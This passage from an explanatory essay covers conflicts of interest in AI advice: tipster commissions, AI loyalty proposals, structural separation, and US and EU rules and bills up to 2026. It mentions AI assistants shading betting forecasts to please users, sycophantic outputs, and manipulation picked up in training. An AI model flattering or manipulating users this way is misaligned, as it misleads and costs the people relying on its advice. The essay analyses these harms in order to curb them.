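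In principle, this settles which duty should take priority, but Khan and Pozen are right about the practical difficulty. A bookmaker can't act in a bettor's interest while taking the other side of her bet. For an assistant that sells subscriptions and advertising, loyalty is at least possible, but a court would need to know why the assistant gave a particular answer. A duty of loyalty would also do little about honest mistakes, such as those of the Canadian financial advisers.

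Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied the idea to machines in *AI loyalty* (2020). They call an AI system loyal to the extent that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible and put the user first. They expected loyal products to have a commercial advantage, and discussed ways to encourage them, from market pressure to strict regulation.

Market pressure works only if customers can tell whether a model serves their interests, and they often mistake flattery for objectivity. Instructing a model to serve those interests doesn't reliably work either, as the tests with sponsored flights showed.

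Other proposals would give the user an AI agent. In 2025 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and Stanford University began a project called Loyal Agents to develop agents that act for consumers. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) summarises, would make large platforms accept an AI agent as a user's authorised representative. Companies that provide these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. An agent could compare the betting app's forecast with several others before the user saw any of them. But the company behind the agent would have its own conflict of interest if it took commissions from bookmakers.

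### Separating advice from profit

A structural rule removes the payment that makes shading profitable. In the formula, it lowers *k* instead of raising *b*, so it also works for advice that nobody can score.

An obvious remedy is to ban bookmakers from paying tipsters a share of their followers' losses. If bookmakers paid a flat fee for each new account instead, a tipster would no longer earn more when a follower chose an accumulator over a single bet. Tipsters would still be tempted to post accumulators, which are popular and may bring in more new accounts. A bookmaker could also restore the old incentive by paying higher flat fees to tipsters whose past recruits lost heavily. To be effective, the ban would have to cover any payment that depends on customers' losses, including flat fees based on the losses of earlier recruits.

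Financial regulators have gone further. Since the end of 2012, Britain has banned commissions on most investment advice to ordinary customers. The strongest objection to such bans is that people with small savings may go without advice if they have to pay for it directly. A betting app that relies on referral fees might also have to charge its users if those fees were banned. Whether users would be worse off depends on how good the free advice was, and they would lose little if the app talked fewer of them into parlays.

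Another option is to keep advice and sales in separate businesses. Loewenstein and colleagues mention rules that led accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting. Cain describes the conflict of interest behind those rules. By 2000, many firms earned more from consulting for the companies they audited than from the audits themselves. Investment banks had a similar conflict because they sought business from companies whose shares their analysts rated. Analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s, and 50 by the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares.

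The Enron ratings don't prove that the fees caused the optimism, since honest analysts can also miss a fraud. But the change in the ratio is hard to explain by the companies' prospects alone.

With separation, a bookmaker's AI assistant would take its probabilities from an outside forecaster paid a fixed fee. An AI company could likewise keep advertising revenue out of the decision about which version of a model to release. Users would still prefer pleasant forecasts, however, and an independent forecaster that wanted to keep its contract would have a reason to shade its forecasts to please them.

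### The law in December 2026

The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule of this kind in July 2023 and later dropped it. The rule would have required brokers and investment advisers to examine whether their use of predictive software put their own interests ahead of investors'. According to the SEC (2023), firms would have had to eliminate any such conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it would not have been enough.

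The SEC's commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two. NAPA, an association of retirement plan advisers, reports that the two dissenters thought it too broad and a threat to innovation. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* quotes a similar complaint from a retirement industry trade group about "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens". The critics had a point, because the proposal covered technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, which could include a lot of ordinary software. The SEC formally withdrew it in June 2025 (*Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025), so any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal. Brokers and advisers still have their older duties to clients, but those duties don't apply to betting apps or general chatbots.

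The European Union's AI Act goes further in principle. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect even if it isn't their objective, so it could apply to emergent shading. A violation would still be hard to prove. A company could argue that a habit its model picked up in training is not "purposefully" manipulative, and an expected loss of $5 on a football bet is unlikely to count as significant harm. Article 50, which took effect in August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested that disclosure in an experiment the week before and found that it made no difference.

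A Texas law, quoted in Prem and Kshirsagar's study of election betting, sets a narrower test. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system that "intentionally aims" to encourage crime. A chatbot that directs Texans to an illegal bet because it learned to be helpful may well fall outside that wording.

In betting, the main American proposal is the SAFE Bet Act. As introduced in 2024, it would have stopped bookmakers from using AI to track customers' gambling, offer them individual promotions or create products such as micro-bets (Office of Rep. Paul Tonko, 2024). Tonko reintroduced it in the current Congress, but Steptoe still listed it as "introduced" on 3 August 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

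The bill's focus on AI is a weakness, because a bookmaker can find its most profitable losing customers with a spreadsheet. A ban on AI tracking could also stop it from using the same data to spot customers in trouble, unless the final text makes an exception. A ban on rewarding people for losing would address the harm more directly. Several states have considered similar bills. *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legislation tracker, listed New York's as pending and those in Illinois and Oklahoma as stalled. State inquiries into DraftKings rely on existing licensing powers.

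Bills about children and chatbots have moved faster. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbots from showing advertisements to minors and from using features such as alerts to keep them talking. The FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could enforce it, according to the Office of Senator Markey (2026). His office announced that the Senate Commerce Committee passed it unanimously on 5 August. A narrower bill from the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, would ban only targeted advertising to children, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*.

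Neither had become law by early August. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with a package that the House of Representatives had already passed and that several senators had called "toothless". Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Daly (2026) objects in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* that Markey's bill would require companies to collect more data. A company can't treat minors differently without some way of telling which users are minors. Extending the advertising ban to everyone would avoid this problem, but it would also eliminate the revenue that pays for free assistants.

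State officials have dealt with sycophancy more directly. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", including independent audits. The letter relied on existing consumer protection law and created no new duties. California regulates companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and a New York bill would ban companion chatbot features that it classifies as unsafe for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 state chatbot bills this year.

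Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that such a patchwork would complicate compliance without protecting children well, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The concern about compliance is reasonable, since a company can hardly retrain its model for each state. But the easiest form of transparency to standardise is a notice that a chatbot is AI, and in both experiments that tested one, it had no detectable effect on users' judgement. An independent audit of whether a model agrees with people who are wrong would be harder to standardise, but each version of a model would need only one.
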